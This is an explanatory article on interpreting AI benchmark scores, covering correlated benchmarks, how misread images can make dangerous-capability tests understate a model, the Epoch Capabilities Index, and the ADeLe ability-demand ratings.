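This figure is only illustrative. The formula assumes that all pairs of benchmarks correlate equally, but Epoch AI found that individual benchmarks' correlations with its overall index ranged from 0.46 to 0.96. The 0.73 is a median of rank correlations, while the formula uses ordinary correlations. The result also depends on which models are compared. If the correlation fell to 0.3 among models of similar strength, the same 17 benchmarks would count as 2.9 independent ones.

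Benchmarks can measure well even when *n* is low. If one ability produces the correlations, it accounts for 73% of the variance in a single benchmark's scores, 92% in the average of four and 98% in the average of 17. Using only four benchmarks is therefore reasonable for measuring that ability alone, but if only one of the 17 tests a particular skill, the other 16 provide little information about that skill.

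The formula also gives the same answer if the correlations come from developers' effort. In that case, a good puzzle score would mainly show that a model's developer had worked hard on everything. The company's shortcut would fail as soon as a developer trained a model specifically on puzzles.

### What a failed picture test can hide

If models fail visual puzzles because they misread the pictures, a low score understates what they can do with text or tools. This matters most when an evaluator treats a low score as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

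Suppose a safety team shows a model a diagram of a factory's computer network and asks it to find a way to break in. The model fails, and the team has to decide whether to release it without extra safeguards. If the model only misread the diagram, an attacker could get round the problem by typing out which machines are connected. A model's performance on text and images can differ greatly, as o3's scores on ConceptARC showed.

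A failure is good evidence of inability only if a model with the ability would probably have passed. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

P(able | failed) = P(failed | able) × P(able) ÷ P(failed)

Suppose the team initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has the ability, and that a model without it would always fail. If a model with the ability would fail only 10% of the time, a failure lowers the team's estimate from 50% to 9%. If difficulty reading diagrams would make an able model fail 90% of the time, a failure lowers the estimate only to 47%. Repeating the test with the same diagram may not help much, since the model may misread it in the same way.

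The team can check for this problem by asking harmless questions about the same diagram, such as how many machines connect to the main server. If the model gets these wrong, its failure to find a way into the network is weak evidence that it lacks the ability to do so. The team should then repeat the test with the network written out as text, and with tools for enlarging the picture and running code. A model that still fails is more likely to lack the ability, although the team may have missed some other obstacle.

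Researchers use the term "elicitation" for such efforts to get the best performance out of a model. A forecasting study summarised in Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* describes its low-elicitation forecasts as conservative, because nobody has optimised the AI agents behind them. Forecasting from unoptimised agents is a cautious way to estimate progress but not to judge danger, where underestimating a model is the more harmful mistake.

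A person who describes the picture for the model may give away part of the reasoning. This is less of a problem in a safety test than in a study of rule-finding, since people who misuse a model can help it too. The evaluator should report how much help the model needed and how much expertise that help required.

Text scores can lead people to overestimate how well a model will work on images. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, did very well on ARC-AGI-2 as text but scored well below people on VRIQ's abstract picture puzzles.

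### Counting objects and shared features

If binding errors cause the failures, an evaluator needs to know how crowded the test pictures were. For example, a company might want a model to read a sales chart with four lines: solid red, dashed red, solid blue and dashed blue. A model with a binding problem might identify all the colours and line styles but attach the dashed red line's values to the dashed blue one.

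Any three of these lines include one pair with the same colour and another pair with the same style, so the chart has four feature triplets by the measure Campbell and colleagues used. If every line had its own colour and style, the chart would have none but would show the same data. The company could redraw its charts this way, show the model one line at a time, or supply the numbers as a table. If the model had a general limit on reasoning instead, none of these changes would help much.

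A single average can hide this weakness. Suppose a model answers correctly for 95% of pictures with up to five objects and 50% of pictures with more than ten. It would score 90.5% on a test where nine out of ten pictures are of the first kind and the rest are of the second, but it would fail half the time for a company whose pictures all had more than ten objects. A test should therefore report accuracy separately for different numbers of objects.

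An evaluation should also report how many features the objects share. More objects give a model more chances to misread one, even if it has no binding problem. To separate misreading from binding errors, the evaluator can keep the number of objects fixed and vary how many features they share.

The binding explanation predicts similar failures in diagrams and crowded photographs. Most of the experiments behind it used coloured shapes and letters, so a company should test models on the kind of pictures it uses before paying to redraw any.

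### What a single index assumes

If skills are separate, each use of a model needs its own test. A company that wants to work out where photographs were taken should test models on photographs like its own, however well they do on puzzles or mathematics. An index that combines many benchmarks could lead the company to choose the wrong model.

The best-known index of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks using the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The method gives each model one number for capability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. It predicts scores from these numbers using the formula from item response theory, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions.

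In the paper, GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 and GPT-4o has 1.77. For a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts scores of 88% for GPT-5 and 33% for GPT-4o.

The method estimates all these numbers together by finding the values that best fit the known scores. The paper had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible combinations were missing. Models tested on several benchmarks make up for this. If the same models do worse on benchmark B than on benchmark A, B is probably harder. The method can then compare a model tested only on easier benchmarks with one tested only on harder ones. Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

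The main assumption is that one number describes a model's capability, which the paper acknowledges is a simplification. Claude models did better than the paper's index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, but several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test of recognising places from images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than predicted on the coding test. The company with the photographs would need to know about these exceptions.

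Epoch AI warns that the index may also give a low score to a highly specialised model that is very capable in its own field. The index requires results on at least four benchmarks, so Vision ARC, which can solve only grid puzzles, could not get a general score at all. Very different models can have similar benchmark scores near 0% or 100%, so the difficulty of a new benchmark that almost every model fails is hard to estimate.

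Epoch AI partly addresses specialisation with separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with 155 points overall might have 160 in mathematics, meaning it does as well in mathematics as a typical model with 160 points overall. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* goes further by giving each model four abilities instead of one.

### How well the index predicts

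The index fits most benchmark scores well. R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for, averaged 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. However, the researchers compared the predictions with scores they had used to fit the formula, so these figures show how well one number summarises known results, which is easier than forecasting new ones. The paper also reports an R² of 0.86 in a table of fits and cross-validation results, but does not make clear whether it refers to scores left out of the fitting.

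A better test uses time horizons from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a set success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Time horizons were not among the 38 benchmarks. The researchers fitted a relation between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon using about 60% of the models with known time horizons, and kept the other 40% to check it. They report an R² of 0.85. Scores on graduate-level science questions alone gave 0.75, and the median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 0.62.

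An index that combines benchmarks can predict a result that was not part of it, which is some support for using a general measure. But METR's tasks were mostly about software, and several of the benchmarks in the index test programming, so this does not show that the index would work equally well for reading charts or solving Bongard problems. The models also differed widely in strength, which makes it easier to predict which ones will do better.

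### Rating what each task demands

The ADeLe Team's method uses 18 abilities instead of a single capability. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) applied it to 16,108 text questions from 20 benchmarks. They wrote a scale for each ability, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. GPT-4o then rated every question on every scale. On a sample of the questions, its ratings agreed well with those of five people.

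To measure a model's ability in an area such as logical reasoning, the researchers use questions that demand at least as much logical reasoning as any other ability. They plot how often the model is right at each level of that demand and fit a curve. The model's ability is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time, so a model with an ability of 4 would get about half the level 4 questions right.

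An ability of this kind depends less on the mix of questions than an average score does. The 2025 preprint by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues illustrates this with Llama 3.1 405B, which correctly answered 62% of 3,786 questions that mainly required knowledge of natural science. If the test had contained 500 copies of each of the 699 hardest questions, the average would have fallen below 40%. The model's estimated ability would still have been 4.3, because its accuracy at each level of difficulty would not have changed.

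The profiles can explain why one model does well on one reasoning test and badly on another, which an average of its scores would not show. A 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in finding rules from examples. A typical question in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, demands only 2, 1 and 0 in these abilities, and the model scored 90.5%. On the hard olympiad problems in OlymMATH, where some demands reach 4 or 5, it scored 13.3%. It scored 59.1% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. GPQA demands less reasoning than OlymMATH's easier problems but more scientific knowledge.

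The researchers trained a small statistical model to predict whether a language model would answer each question correctly, using the 18 demand ratings and a measure of how hard the question is to guess. They compared it with a Llama model trained to make the same prediction from the question's text, and with a simpler method based on word vectors. The table shows the average AUC (0.5 is chance) across 15 language models, with more accurate models weighted more heavily.

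| Questions predicted | Demand ratings | Trained Llama | Word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Unseen tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Unseen benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings are no better than the trained Llama at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their advantage is clearest on unseen benchmarks, which matter most to someone planning a new use. The ratings also gave more accurate probabilities. On unseen benchmarks, their average calibration error (the gap between predicted and actual success rates) was 0.04, compared with 0.12 for the trained Llama.

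These results cannot be compared directly with the Epoch Capabilities Index, because an R² of 0.85 measures how well an index predicts models' time horizons, while an AUC of 0.75 measures how well predictions separate the questions one model gets right from those it gets wrong. To find out which method forecasts better, a researcher would have to use both to predict the same unseen scores.

The ADeLe Team criticises Epoch AI's index because it uses one dimension and its scale shifts as models and benchmarks change. Epoch AI accepts that new results can slightly change a model's score even when there is no new data for that model. ADeLe avoids this by fixing its scales in advance and measuring each model separately. But its predictions were less accurate for OpenAI's o1, one of the strongest models tested, with an AUC of 0.71 on unseen benchmarks, compared with 0.83 for GPT-4o. The researchers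 say the collection has too few very hard questions, and this is probably a bigger problem for the models of late 2026.

The researchers defined ADeLe's 18 scales by what tasks require, not by what happens inside a model, so the scales don't prove that a model has 18 separate abilities. They found that reasoning models improved on several scales at once, including logic, picking out relevant information and understanding other people's minds. One change inside a model could have produced all these gains, so someone who believes in a shared cause can also use ADeLe.

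The first version covers only text, so it cannot predict whether a model will fail because a question is shown as a picture. An extended version could rate each picture for the number of objects, the features they share and how precisely the model must locate them. It could then predict when a model would do better with text, which neither a puzzle score nor a general index can do.

### What a benchmark report should state

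A benchmark's name is a poor guide to what it measures. Zhou and colleagues checked whether each of 20 benchmarks placed a wide range of demands on the abilities it was meant to test and only low demands on others. None met both criteria. For example, MedCalcBench is meant to test medical calculations, but its results depended largely on whether a model could find the relevant information in the question.

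Advice on building benchmarks often focuses on problems other than how to interpret low scores. In the supplement to their paper, Zhou and colleagues note that BetterBench, a list of 46 good practices, deals mostly with reproducibility, documentation and statistical significance. A benchmark could follow most of these practices and still leave readers to guess what a low score means.

For abstract puzzles, a report should state at least the format, the tools, how people were tested and what conclusion the score supports. The results for o3 on ConceptARC show how this could work:

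| What to report | o3 on ConceptARC |
|---|---|
| Format | 5.6% from images, 77.1% from integers |
| Tools and effort | Medium reasoning effort; Python raised the image score to 29.2% |
| Human comparison | 73% from images, with one attempt counted; people drew their answers, while o3 wrote integers |
| Supported conclusion | o3 rarely produces the right grid from an image without tools |
| Unsupported conclusion | o3 cannot work out the rules |

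The report should also give results by object count, feature overlap and rule difficulty, ideally from a crossed design, so that readers can find the score closest to their own use. The human comparison should say who took part, how long they had and what aids they could use. Whether a model scores above or below the average person is weak evidence of whether it can do a specialist's job.

Evaluators testing for a dangerous ability should also report an estimate of how often a model with that ability would still fail the test. They could get this estimate by giving harmless tasks of similar difficulty, in the same format, to models known to solve those tasks as text. Without it, they can report that the model did not show the ability under the conditions tested, but not that the model lacks it.
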